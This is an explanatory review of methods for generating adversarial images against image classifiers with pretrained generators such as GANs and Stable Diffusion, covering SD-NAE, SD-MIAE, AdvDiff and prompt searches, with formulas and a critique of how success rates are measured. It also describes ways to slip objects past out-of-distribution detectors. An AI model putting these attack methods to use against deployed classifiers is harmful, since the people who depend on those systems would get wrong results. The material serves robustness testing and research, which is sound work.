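# Generating adversarial examples for new datasets with Stable Diffusion and other pretrained models

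## Adversarial images and the pretrained models used to make them

An adversarial example is an input made or chosen so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong although a person would label it correctly. An image classifier, for instance, gives each picture one label from a fixed list, and an adversarial example for it might be a picture that people easily recognise as a lion but the classifier labels as something else. Researchers make such images to find out where a classifier fails. Since 2023, many have made them with general-purpose image generators, especially Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description (a prompt) into a picture. These generators are already trained on a very broad range of images, so a tester can in principle use one to make adversarial examples for a new dataset without first training a generator on it.

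### Small changes and unrestricted ones

The older method starts with a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes every pixel slightly. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a common limit of 4/255 allows each value to change by at most 4. An algorithm then searches within the limit for the change that most increases the classifier's error. The best-known algorithm, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates how each pixel affects the error, takes a small step that increases the error, brings any pixel that exceeds the limit back within it, and repeats.

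The limit keeps the change hard to see, so the picture's original label still applies and the tester can keep it without asking anyone.

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that a small pixel change is sufficient, but not necessary, to leave human judgement of an image unchanged. People still recognise a car when the light changes or somebody repaints the road. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) turned a grey road blue, which is a large change in pixel values, and the classifier labelled the scene a tench, a kind of fish, even though the car was still in plain view.

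An unrestricted adversarial example is a natural-looking image that a classifier mislabels but people still label correctly. The requirement that it look natural excludes fooling images, which are patterns of noise that a classifier labels with high confidence but that look like nothing to people. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) sorts the methods for making unrestricted adversarial examples into those that bend shapes, those that alter texture or style, and those that shift hue and saturation.

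A natural adversarial example is a realistic image, photographed or generated, that a classifier gets wrong without any added noise pattern. Researchers first collected these by searching large numbers of real photographs for ones that classifiers got wrong. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SD-NAE*, object that this method is passive, because testers can only use the failures they find and cannot choose what kind to get.

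Dropping the pixel limit has a price. Without it nothing guarantees that the label survives, so somebody has to look at the pictures.

### Generators trained for one dataset

One way to find such pictures is to search inside an image generator. In 2017 Zhao, Dua and Singh, in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, mapped an existing image to a generator's internal code and looked for adversarial examples close to that code. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did without the existing image and made their pictures from scratch. Their generator was a class-conditional GAN. A GAN (generative adversarial network) consists of two networks trained against each other, one producing images and one trying to tell them from real ones. "Class-conditional" means that the generator $g$ takes two inputs, a list of random numbers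 $z$ and a class label $y$, and returns an image of that class. The tester fixes the label, say the digit 3, and searches over $z$ for a 3 that the target classifier $f$ reads as an 8. The search minimises

$$
\underbrace{-\log f(t\mid x)}_{\text{fool the target}}\;+\;\lambda_1\,\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_i\big[\,|z_i-z^0_i|-\epsilon\,\big]_+}_{\text{stay near the start}}\;+\;\lambda_2\,\underbrace{\big(-\log c(s\mid x)\big)}_{\text{keep the class}}
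$$

Here $s$ is the intended class (the 3), $t$ is the wrong answer (the 8), $x=g(z,s)$ is the generated image, and the bracket with a plus sign counts negative values as zero. The first term falls as the target classifier grows more confident in the wrong answer. The middle term penalises $z$ for being far from a random starting point $z^0$, which stops every search from ending at the same image. The last term requires a second classifier $c$, trained along with the GAN, to keep recognising the intended class. This classifier is a weak substitute for a person because, as *AT-GAN* (2019) explains, $c$ can recognise the intended class in an image that doesn't look real to a person. Song and colleagues therefore had five crowd workers label each image and took the majority vote.

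They ran the search on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CelebA (faces, sorted into male and female). The tests were white-box, meaning that the tester has the target classifier's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how its output changes when the input changes slightly. On MNIST they attacked two classifiers with certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that small pixel changes cannot alter the answer on most images. For the stronger defence, the proof limited the success rate of any attack that changed pixel values by at most 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) to 5.8%, while the GAN search succeeded 88.8% of the time. The proof is still valid, as the researchers note, because it doesn't cover images made from scratch.

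Every image in that experiment fooled the classifier by construction, so 88.8% is the share of images that people assigned to the intended digit. This share varied a good deal between digits and was only 57.3% for images meant to be a 1.

They also attacked classifiers that had been through adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. The search had to make the classifier give one particular wrong answer, and it succeeded 85.2% of the time on MNIST, 84.2% on SVHN and 91.1% on CelebA. When annotators saw a synthetic image next to a real MNIST digit, they picked out the synthetic one 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For pixel attacks strong enough to match the search's success rate, they picked out the altered image 92.9% of the time.

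The images were less effective at transfer, which means fooling a model other than the one they were made against. Testers rely on transfer in black-box tests, where they can't access the target's weights or gradients. Song and colleagues tested the images that people had accepted on other MNIST classifiers. An ordinary network that scored 99.3% on clean digits still scored 92.7% on these images. Adding a faint optimised noise pattern made the images transfer better, and the largest drop was from 98.2% to 63.0%, for a certified classifier.

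All of this depended on having a good GAN for each dataset, because a generator takes that dataset's classes as its label input and produces images like the ones it was trained on. Anyone who wanted to test a classifier of dog breeds had to collect dog pictures and train another generator. Song and colleagues had trained theirs on every image available, including the test sets. Training a single GAN on all kinds of images was not a simple alternative. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) observe in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that GANs' good results were mostly confined to data of limited variety, since their training procedure does not scale easily to complex mixtures of images. Bhattad and colleagues likewise described the GAN attacks of the time as usually unable to handle ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

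The choice of test data came to depend on which generators were available. Poursaeed and colleagues moved to StyleGAN, a much better GAN with finer control over the image, and chose the scene dataset LSUN partly because StyleGAN already covered it. Years later, Lin and colleagues retried the 2018 search on ten easily recognised classes using BigGAN, a strong GAN already trained on ImageNet. Their best success rate was 14.0%. Some images barely changed, and others collapsed into nonsense. The method evidently needs a well-behaved search space as well as a generator that covers the dataset.

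Bhattad and colleagues took an existing network that colours black-and-white photographs and searched for colourings that fooled a classifier. Changing the network's weights produced unrealistic colours, but changing only its inputs (the colour hints and their positions) produced natural-looking images that still fooled a standard ImageNet classifier more than 99% of the time. This method can change only an image's colours. Latent diffusion models can redraw the whole image, and most attacks that use them also leave the weights unchanged.

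### How latent diffusion works

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. Doing this on full-size pixel images takes a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues estimate that training the strongest such models takes 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Their latent diffusion model, the design behind Stable Diffusion, works on a compressed version of the image instead.

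The compression comes from an autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder $E$ shrinks an image $x$ to a smaller array of numbers, the latent $z_0=E(x)$, and the decoder $D$ turns a latent back into an image. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. The latent drops fine detail that people hardly notice and keeps what the image shows. Developers train the autoencoder once and can reuse it for many diffusion models.

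Next comes the noise schedule, a fixed list of numbers $\alpha_1>\alpha_2>\dots>\alpha_T$ that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. (Some papers write $\bar\alpha_t$ for the same quantity.) The noised latent at step $t$ is

$$
z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),
$$

where $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise of the same size as the latent. With $\alpha_t=0.25$, for instance, the picture enters with weight 0.5 and the noise with weight 0.87. By the last step almost nothing of the picture is left.

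The denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives a noised latent, the step number and a prompt describing the picture, and estimates the noise in the latent. Training repeatedly adds known noise to the latents of real images and corrects the network's estimate. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, looks up a list of numbers for each (the token's embedding), and combines these lists into a text embedding $c$ for the whole prompt. The denoising network uses this embedding in its cross-attention layers, which compare each part of the latent with each token and mix in the tokens that match best. The word "cat" can therefore affect the region where the cat is taking shape.

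To generate an image, one draws a random latent $z_T$ and removes the noise step by step. Earlier samplers added fresh randomness at every step. The method that most attacks use, the denoising diffusion implicit model or DDIM, from Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, can do without it. (This is Jiaming Song; the GAN search of 2018 was Yang Song's, and Stefano Ermon worked on both.) One deterministic DDIM step is

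$$
z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\underbrace{\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\tilde\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}}_{\text{estimate of the clean latent}}+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\tilde\epsilon ,
$$

where $\tilde\epsilon$ is the network's noise estimate. The fraction is the first formula solved for $z_0$, so it gives the network's current guess at the finished latent. The step then puts noise back on that guess, slightly less than before. The sampler can skip most of the training steps, and a few dozen usually suffice. After the last one the decoder turns the latent into pixels.

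The noise estimate in that formula carries a tilde because Stable Diffusion adjusts it first. Left to itself, the network follows prompts rather loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, strengthen the prompt by running the network twice, once with the text embedding and once with the embedding $\varnothing$ of an empty prompt, and exaggerating the difference:

$$
\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big].
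$$

At $w=1$ this is the plain estimate for the prompt. Higher values give pictures that fit the prompt better and vary less. Stable Diffusion's default is $w=7.5$. (Ho and Salimans use $w=0$ for the plain estimate, so their values are one lower.)

Two features of this process matter to an attacker. First, the DDIM step is deterministic, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same image. Second, every operation in the chain is differentiable, so a tester can calculate how a small change to anything earlier in the chain would affect a classifier's error on the finished image.

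Some attacks start from a real photograph and need inversion, which runs the generation process backwards to find the noise that would regenerate the photograph. The tester encodes the photograph and applies the DDIM step in reverse, adding the noise that the network predicts, until the latent looks like pure noise. Undoing a step exactly requires the network's estimate at the noisier latent, which is not yet known, so the method uses the estimate at the cleaner latent instead. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found that this approximation does the most harm in the first few steps away from the clean image, and that the error remains even with a thousand steps. They worked with simpler diffusion models, without prompts or latent compression.

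Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, showed on Stable Diffusion that when a prompt guides generation, a large guidance weight magnifies the accumulated error, so the regenerated picture visibly differs from the photograph. To correct this, they keep the model and the prompt fixed and tune the empty prompt's embedding separately for each step until the process reproduces the photograph.

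### Where an attack can act

The generated image depends on the prompt, the guidance, the starting noise and the intermediate latents. An attacker can alter any of these without changing the generator's weights.

The attacker writes an ordinary prompt, such as "a high-quality image of a cat", then keeps the words fixed and slightly changes their embedding to raise the classifier's error. SD-NAE, a method by Lin and colleagues, changes only the embedding of the class word.

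Guidance can also be used to make adversarial images. Before classifier-free guidance, researchers steered diffusion models with the gradient of a separate classifier, pushing each step towards images that the classifier would label correctly. Ho and Salimans noted that this could be seen as an adversarial attack on the classifier. Steering towards a wrong label makes the attack deliberate. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) build their attack on this idea in *AdvDiff* and present it as usable with any pretrained conditional diffusion model. However, the image is still full of noise halfway through the process, and ordinary classifiers are not trained on such input. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey that catalogues eighteen diffusion attacks on image classifiers, describe one that perturbs the predicted clean image at each step instead. Instruct2Attack,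 which edits a photograph according to a written instruction, also steers the denoising adversarially.

Changing the starting noise $z_T$ is the method most similar to the 2018 search, which changed the GAN's random numbers. It seems to work poorly. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, it fooled the classifier in 10% of attempts, compared with 43.5% for changing the class word's embedding. They suspect that the gradient fades as it passes back through all the denoising steps. That would fit the model's design, because the starting noise enters only once, before the first step, while the prompt enters at every step, including the last.

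The remaining option is to alter the intermediate latents. The attacker usually inverts a photograph, alters the resulting latent, and denoises it again. In a comparison of methods, *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes two well-known ones, DiffAttack and the Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), as applying the classifier's gradient directly in the space of DDIM latents. A latent recovered after a few inversion steps still holds most of the photograph's layout, while one recovered after all of them is an estimate of the starting noise, so this approach overlaps with the previous one. Any inversion error is already in the picture before the attack begins.

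### What a new dataset must supply

The pretrained generator removes the most expensive item on the old list. Some items remain.

The attack starts from either class names or images. Attacks that use a prompt need names that the text encoder represents well and that have only one meaning. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, and a bare prompt could produce either. Attacks that start from photographs avoid this problem, but the photographs must be available. In both cases the generator must be able to generate the subject. Mokady and colleagues note that very specific objects that are not widespread in the training data are hard for text-guided models to synthesise, so this may be a problem for specialised datasets.

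The dataset also needs labels, which should be checked because they may be wrong. The tester assumes that an image generated from a prompt for a hamster shows a hamster, and that a photograph's original label is still correct after editing.

Finally, the attack needs a classifier with usable gradients. In a white-box test this is the target itself. In a transfer test it is a surrogate model, which the tester can fully inspect and attacks in place of the target. If the dataset is truly new, somebody has to train that classifier on it, so only the generator needs no training. Some defences also distort a classifier's gradients without making it much more robust. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) avoids gradients by searching a GAN's latent space, submitting images to the target and using its outputs to guide the search. However, this requires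 repeated access to the target, and using a GAN again ties the attack to one domain.

### How testers score the images

The main result in nearly every study is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in misclassification. Alotaibi and Ahmed define it relative to a judge chosen in advance, and the choice of judge can change the result a great deal. For example, an attack that turns an image of a cat into one of a dog fails if a person must confirm the true label, but succeeds if nobody checks, because the classifier no longer labels it "cat".

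Researchers often use two automatic measures, LPIPS and FID, in place of human judgments of images. LPIPS passes two images through a neural network and measures the distance between their features; a lower value means that the images should look more alike. Mokady and colleagues use it to check how close an edited photograph stays to the original. Because LPIPS needs an original, it suits attacks that edit photographs better than attacks that generate images from a prompt. FID compares the feature statistics of two sets of images, typically generated and real ones, so it does not measure whether any single image is believable. A lower FID means that the generated set is closer to the real one.

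Both scores are computed with neural networks, so they may share weaknesses with the classifiers under attack. Ho and Salimans asked whether steering a generator with a classifier's gradient improved its FID only because the gradient was adversarial to networks like the one used to compute FID. This concern is stronger for a method designed to fool a classifier.

Many studies also test their images against defences, usually adversarial training. Another defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an incoming image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model before classification. The noise hides a faint pixel pattern, and the diffusion model restores the picture without it. A repainted road or a reshaped ear should be more likely to survive, because the diffusion model treats it as part of the picture.

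## White-box tests that change a word's embedding: SD-NAE

SD-NAE (Stable Diffusion for Natural Adversarial Examples) alters the embedding of a single word in the prompt. Lin and colleagues posted the method in 2023 and presented it in 2024 in the Tiny Papers track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### How the search works

With the prompt "A high-quality image of a cat", the search may change only the embedding of "cat". The other words keep their embeddings, the starting noise stays the same, and the text encoder, the diffusion model and the target classifier keep their weights. If $e_k$ is the original embedding of the class word and $\hat e_k$ the altered one, the search solves

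$$
\min_{\hat e_k}\;\underbrace{L\big(f(G(z_T,c)),\,y\big)}_{\text{fool the target}}\;+\;\lambda\,\underbrace{R(\hat e_k,e_k)}_{\text{stay near the word}},\qquad c=\mathrm{Enc}(e_0,\dots,\hat e_k,\dots,e_{K-1}).
$$

Here $\mathrm{Enc}$ is the text encoder, $c$ is the text embedding of the whole prompt, $G$ is the generator that turns starting noise $z_T$ into the finished image $x$, and $f$ is the target classifier. If the tester wants one particular wrong answer $y$, $L$ is the cross-entropy $-\log f(y\mid x)$, as in the GAN search of 2018. If any wrong answer will do, the tester sets $y$ to the correct label, "cat", and reverses the sign, so the search lowers the classifier's confidence in that label.

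The regulariser $R$ is a distance between the two embeddings. It is meant to keep the picture a cat, on the assumption that a slightly altered "cat" still means cat. Lin and colleagues tested this assumption by moving class embeddings in a random direction by growing amounts, and the pictures kept their subject while the shift was small. They add that $\lambda$ can often be zero when the search is short. A short search already limits the shift, because the optimiser, Adam, moves each number in the embedding by roughly the learning rate at every step. With their learning rate of 0.001 and 20 steps, no number can shift by much more than 0.02.

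At each optimization step, the generator produces an image from the fixed noise and the current embedding, and the classifier labels it. The tester then backpropagates the loss through the classifier, the image decoder, every denoising step and the text encoder, and updates the embedding. Because the generator recreates the whole image each time, a small change in the embedding can alter the colour, background, viewing angle or style.

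The same search can also attack the detectors that many systems use to catch objects belonging to none of the classifier's classes. Such a detector flags an input as unfamiliar when the classifier's highest class probability falls below a threshold. To get an unfamiliar object past the detector, the tester prompts for that object and minimises the cross-entropy towards any known class, so that the classifier gives that class a high probability. To make the detector reject an ordinary cat, the tester keeps the cat prompt and minimises the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and a uniform distribution, so that no class gets a high probability. Lin and colleagues propose both variants but report results only for plain misclassification.

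### The experiment on ten classes

Lin and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 random ImageNet classes and tested them on the target model, a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet. They kept the 25 classes for which the model classified at least 90% of the images correctly. From these they picked by hand ten whose meaning they found clear: broccoli, candle, forklift, fountain, gorilla, strawberry, hamster, jellyfish, lion and microphone. For each of the ten, they prepared 20 starting latents that produced a correctly classified image, for 200 runs in total.

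Lin and colleagues used a small version of Stable Diffusion so that the work would fit on one 24 GB graphics card. It generates 128 by 128 pixel images, which they enlarged to 224 by 224 for the classifier. Each run had 20 optimisation steps. They counted a run as a success if, at any step, the classifier mislabelled the image and they judged that it still showed the intended class.

By this measure, 87 of the 200 runs succeeded, or 43.5%. Lin and colleagues call this figure a lower bound because they rejected any picture whose subject had changed, even if the classifier also got the new subject wrong. However, the judges knew what each picture was supposed to show, and knowing to look for a hamster makes it easier to see one in an unclear picture.

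Successful runs took 9.66 steps on average to find the first adversarial example. Generating one image took about 22 GB of memory and one minute, largely because the gradient must pass through all 20 denoising steps. Lin and colleagues expect memory use and generation time to fall considerably with newer diffusion models that need only one to four denoising steps.

For broccoli, 8 of the 100 pictures (8%) from the unaltered prompt looked strange or unnatural, as did 24 of the 400 (6%) that the search produced. The second share is lower, but the search started only from pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, which had probably already excluded some of the odd ones. An unnatural picture at one step does not spoil a run, since another step may still produce a good one.

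### Why the class word works best

Lin and colleagues tried the same search on other inputs to the generator. Changing the whole text embedding $c$ succeeded in 20% of runs, and changing the starting latent succeeded in 10%. Both rates are less than half the rate for changing the class word.

SD-NAE attributes the latent's result to the fading gradient and suggests that changes to the text embedding are spread over too many tokens. The encoder pads every prompt to a fixed length with meaningless tokens, and altering the parts of $c$ that correspond to the padding or to "high-quality" has little effect on the picture. Changing the embedding of "cat" affects the subject directly.

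This is plausible, but the step size could be the reason instead. The entries of the starting latent are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, while Lin and colleagues measure shifts in the word embedding in thousandths. If all the searches used the same learning rate and the same 20 steps, the latent's entries could move by only about 2% of their standard deviation, which would hardly change the picture. A fair comparison would tune the step size separately for each input. Lin and colleagues did vary the settings when they retried the older GAN search on BigGAN, and the 14.0% is their best result.

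### Would fresh images do as well?

A run of SD-NAE gives the classifier up to 20 chances to make a mistake, and one mistake is enough. A tester could also get 20 chances without any optimisation, by leaving the prompt alone and drawing new starting noise each time. If the classifier gets a share $p$ of such pictures wrong, the probability of at least one error in 20 draws is

$$
1-(1-p)^{20}.
$$

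For a class with a 10% error rate, the highest that the screening allowed, the chance of at least one error in 20 tries is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. At a 1% error rate, it is about 18%. A 2.8% error rate would be enough to match SD-NAE's 43.5%.

Lin and colleagues started only from images that the classifier labelled correctly, so that they could attribute later errors to the optimisation. This rules out errors that were already present, but not those that would have appeared anyway once the image started to change. Plain resampling is the obvious control. A second control would shift the embedding by the same amount in random directions, to test whether the gradient matters. Lin and colleagues had generated images with such random shifts, but used them only to check whether the subject was still there.

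The control needs the same human check as the attack. If the generator draws a malformed green lump for "broccoli", a classifier that gives it another label has not made a mistake, and counting such images as errors would inflate the error rate on fresh draws. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) estimates that even a strong generator, Google's Imagen, draws the wrong object 1.45% of the time when the prompt is unambiguous. At that rate, a set of 20 draws would contain at least one wrong object about a quarter of the time.

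Neither Lin and colleagues nor the two groups that later reran SD-NAE made this comparison. Lin and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy on fresh images for each class during the screening, but they report only the 90% threshold. Haque, Li and colleagues (2024) provide the nearest substitute in *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum*. They used the same small generator and a ResNet-50 on a partly different set of ten classes, and report a 4% error rate for unmodified pictures. They say they kept only starting pictures that the classifier got right, so the 4% presumably describes the pictures before that selection. With $p=0.04$, 20 fresh draws would contain at least one error about 56% of the time, more than the 44% that SD-NAE achieved in their rerun.

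That calculation overestimates the chance that resampling will find an error, because it assumes that every class has the same error rate. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports error rates for images of ten animals that the commercial generator Midjourney made from plain prompts. The average rate is 4.1%, which would give a 57% chance of at least one error in 20 draws. But dogs account for most of that average, with a rate of 29.2%, and six of the animals had no errors. Calculating the chance for each animal first and then averaging gives only about 25%.

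Computing time also matters. Haque and colleagues measured 2 seconds for a plain picture and 17 seconds for an SD-NAE run, so a tester could draw about eight fresh pictures in the time of one run. At a 4% error rate, eight draws contain at least one error 28% of the time. The search may well be better than resampling on equal computing time and worse on an equal number of pictures, but the published numbers don't settle this.

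The experiment found 87 cases in which a slight change to one word's embedding turned a picture that the classifier got right into one that it got wrong, while Lin and colleagues still recognised the subject. A tester can compare the two pictures and form an idea of what went wrong. The 43.5% is not an estimate of how often the classifier fails in use, because the search looked for failures and the classes were chosen by hand from among the easy ones.

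### When the generator is at fault

The loss in SD-NAE falls whenever the classifier becomes less confident that the image shows a cat. This can happen because the search has found a cat that the classifier gets wrong, or because it has found an embedding for which the generator no longer draws a cat, in which case the classifier is right. The gradient doesn't distinguish between the two, so only the regulariser, the short search and the human judge guard against the second.

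Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this objection in general form in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*. They argue that when the search runs through the whole generator, it is hard to say whether the result is an adversarial example for the classifier or for the generator. They reran SD-NAE on all 1,000 ImageNet labels, with six images per label, and compared each image with one the same generator had made without the attack. The average LPIPS distance between the two was 0.457 when ResNet-50 guided the search, compared with 0.201 for a standard pixel attack and 0.023 for VENOM, an attack that alters the latents during denoising.

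A large distance is acceptable in itself, because an unrestricted adversarial example may look quite different from its starting point. But Hu and colleagues also looked at the pictures and found that their meaning had drifted. Haque and colleagues found the same problem when they reran SD-NAE. It produced a human for "hamster", a tiger for "monarch" (the butterfly) and a forest for "fountain", and the drift grew with the number of steps. Both groups were promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to pick bad examples, but one would expect this weakness from the loss function.

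With ResNet-50 guiding the search, SD-NAE had a success rate of 47.4%, averaged over six classifiers including ResNet-50. Hu and colleagues counted a success only if the classifier had labelled the companion image correctly. They suspect that changes in what the pictures show explain part of this rate, because a picture that no longer shows a hamster counts as a success against any classifier that doesn't label it a hamster. SD-NAE also had the highest automatic image-quality score of the five methods in that comparison, but that score doesn't measure whether a picture shows the right thing.

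Some of the successes may also be due to ImageNet's fine distinctions. It has separate classes for the great white shark and the tiger shark, for example, and confusing them is a mild error. Hu and colleagues therefore ran a second test that counted a wrong answer as a success only if it fell outside a broader category, and SD-NAE's success rate dropped to 31.8%. The prompts in this test also named the broader category, which may have contributed to the drop by making the pictures more typical.

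### SD-MIAE

Haque and colleagues built on SD-NAE with a method they call SD-MIAE, for "Stable Diffusion-based Momentum Integrated Adversarial Examples". It fooled the classifier in 79% of 100 runs, against 44% for SD-NAE, with a manual check that the images still resembled their class. The name suggests a better search over embeddings, but the momentum belongs to a second stage that works on the pixels of the finished picture. That stage repeats

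$$
m_{t+1}=\mu\,m_t+\frac{\nabla_x \ell(f(x_t),y)}{\lVert\nabla_x \ell(f(x_t),y)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(m_{t+1}),
$$

where $x_t$ is now the image after $t$ pixel steps, $\ell$ is the classifier's error on the correct label $y$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The momentum $m$ accumulates the gradients of earlier steps, which steadies the direction of the change. A limit $\epsilon$ caps the total change to any pixel.

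The second stage is an ordinary pixel attack applied to a generated picture. When $\epsilon$ is zero it does nothing, and the success rate is 44%, the same as for SD-NAE alone, so the added pattern accounts for the whole gain of 35 percentage points. Haque and colleagues chose $\epsilon=0.2$ and $\mu=1$. Their algorithm keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so 0.2 corresponds to 51 of the 255 colour levels, far above the common limit of 4. They describe the result as imperceptible but acknowledge that larger values leave visible artefacts.

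The pixel stage helps keep the image's subject because it fools the classifier without changing the embedding any further. But the images are then no longer natural adversarial examples, which by definition contain no added noise pattern. A tester who wants to know whether a classifier can handle unusual but realistic hamsters learns little from the extra 35 points.

Haque and colleagues also tried to force one particular wrong label, the class just before the correct one in ImageNet's numbering. SD-NAE never succeeded, and SD-MIAE succeeded in 7% of runs. Forcing a specific label usually required changing the class word's embedding so much that the image no longer showed the intended object. This limits the method in practice, although the loss in principle allows the tester to choose any wrong label.

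### Searching over readable prompts

An embedding a few hundredths away from "cat" corresponds to no word, so the tester gets a picture that fools the classifier but no description of the circumstances in which it fails. Other researchers search over human-readable prompts, using only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients.

Wiles and colleagues first measure how often a ResNet-50 fails on pictures generated from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". This measurement is missing for SD-NAE. They then describe the failures with a captioning model, use each caption as a new prompt, and measure the failure rate again. Finally, they test the sentences of a successful caption one at a time to find which part causes the failures.

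| Subject | Failures, plain prompt | Added phrase | Failures with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | "the background is green" | 0.64% |
| Fly | 0.48% | "it is on a flower" | 4.11% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | "it is in a net" | 6.31% |

The classifier labeled the fly a bee in 0.0014% of the plain pictures and in 0.72% of those with a flower. Its typical error on the crayfish was "chainlink fence". Wiles and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on the flower as a clue that the insect is a bee, and cannot determine whether the net or the crayfish is the main subject.

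The plain failure rates are much lower than Haque and colleagues' 4%, partly because Wiles and colleagues looked at the classifier's top three answers and excused confusions between closely related classes. The failure rate also depends on the generator. When Wiles and colleagues gave the plain fly prompt to DALL·E 2, the classifier recognised only 18 of 30 pictures as flies. A tester running the resampling control therefore has to measure the error rate on the generator being used.

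Low failure rates on generated pictures don't prove that a classifier is good either. On real ImageNet test photographs of the same three subjects, the ResNet-50 failed 16%, 8% and 18% of the time. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generator produces more typical examples than photographers take. Their automatic search also missed cases that a person might think of. Persian cats walking in snow caused failures 8.15% of the time, far more than the green background that the search found.

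Zhu and colleagues search more aggressively, using a genetic algorithm to fill a sentence template with slots for the number of animals, their colour, appearance and gesture, the background, the weather and the viewing angle. The algorithm starts with 20 random prompts per animal, scores each by how often its pictures fool the classifier, combines words from the better prompts, and occasionally swaps a word at random. In each round it also deletes two of the worst prompt's words from the vocabulary, which cut the number of queries from 201 to 127 in one test. After at most eight rounds, the team uses Midjourney to generate eight pictures from each surviving prompt.

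A ResNet-101 misclassified 84.7% of these pictures. As a control, Zhu and colleagues filled the slots at random, which produced errors in 36.5% of pictures, compared with 4.1% for plain prompts. Unusual descriptions therefore account for a good part of the errors even without a search. These rates are per picture, so they aren't directly comparable with SD-NAE's 43.5%, which is based on the best of 20 attempts. At 36.5% per picture, 20 random draws would almost certainly include at least one error.

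No person confirmed the labels behind the 84.7%. To keep the animal in the picture, the score for each prompt includes a second term, which uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to measure how similar the picture is to a phrase like "a photo of a cat". In a separate test, ten volunteers rated how clearly pictures showed the intended animal on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 8.1 with the CLIP term and 3.3 without it, so a search that scores prompts only on errors evidently loses the subject here too. However, CLIP is an imperfect check. Hu and colleagues found that CLIP scores for their own adversarial images depended on which classifier the images had been made to fool, which suggests that the attack had partly affected CLIP.

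The search tended to select words such as "foggy", "humid", "stretching", "wearing clothes" and "green". Images such as a green dog in glasses are not natural examples, but fog and stretching are ordinary enough that Zhu and colleagues could look for them in real photographs. The classifier got 42% wrong of 50 pictures that Google returned for searches such as "a cat is stretching", compared with 14% for searches with random words. Wiles and colleagues made a similar check with 30 photographs per query. When the search was for flies on flowers instead of just flies, the number mistaken for bees rose from zero to two. When the search for crayfish mentioned a net, the number labelled as chainlink fences rose from zero to four.

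## White-box tests that steer the denoising steps

SD-NAE generates a complete image and then sends the classifier's gradient back through every denoising step. Other white-box attacks alter the image during denoising. Ordinary guidance pulls each step towards the class in the prompt, and adversarial guidance adds a small push towards a wrong label. In the simplest version, the gradient passes only through the target classifier and the image decoder, which saves a lot of time. On the same graphics card, Hu and colleagues measured 24 seconds per image for SD-NAE and 3 seconds for VENOM, an attack of this kind.

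### The update rule in AdvDiff

*AdvDiff* starts from a sampler that draws fresh noise at every step. From the noised image $x_t$, the diffusion model computes a mean for the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$, and the sampler adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. Classifier-free guidance aims this step at the true class $y$. The attack then adds one term:

$$
x^{*}_{t-1}=\underbrace{x_{t-1}}_{\text{ordinary step, true class}}+\;\underbrace{s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\log f(\tilde y\mid x_{t-1})}_{\text{nudge towards the wrong label}}
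$$

Here $f(\tilde y\mid x)$ is the probability that the target classifier assigns to the wrong label $\tilde y$, and $s$ is the strength of the nudge. In a latent diffusion model, $x_t$ is the noised latent, which the attacker must decode before the classifier can label it.

The factor $\sigma_t^2$ comes from Bayes' theorem. The attacker wants an image that is likely under the diffusion model and also likely to receive the wrong label, so the sampler's bell curve, with mean $m$, has to be multiplied by the classifier's probability. If the logarithm of that probability is roughly linear near $m$, with gradient $g$, the exponent of the product is

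$$
-\frac{\lVert x-m\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+s\,g\cdot(x-m)=-\frac{\lVert x-(m+s\,\sigma_t^2 g)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant}.
$$

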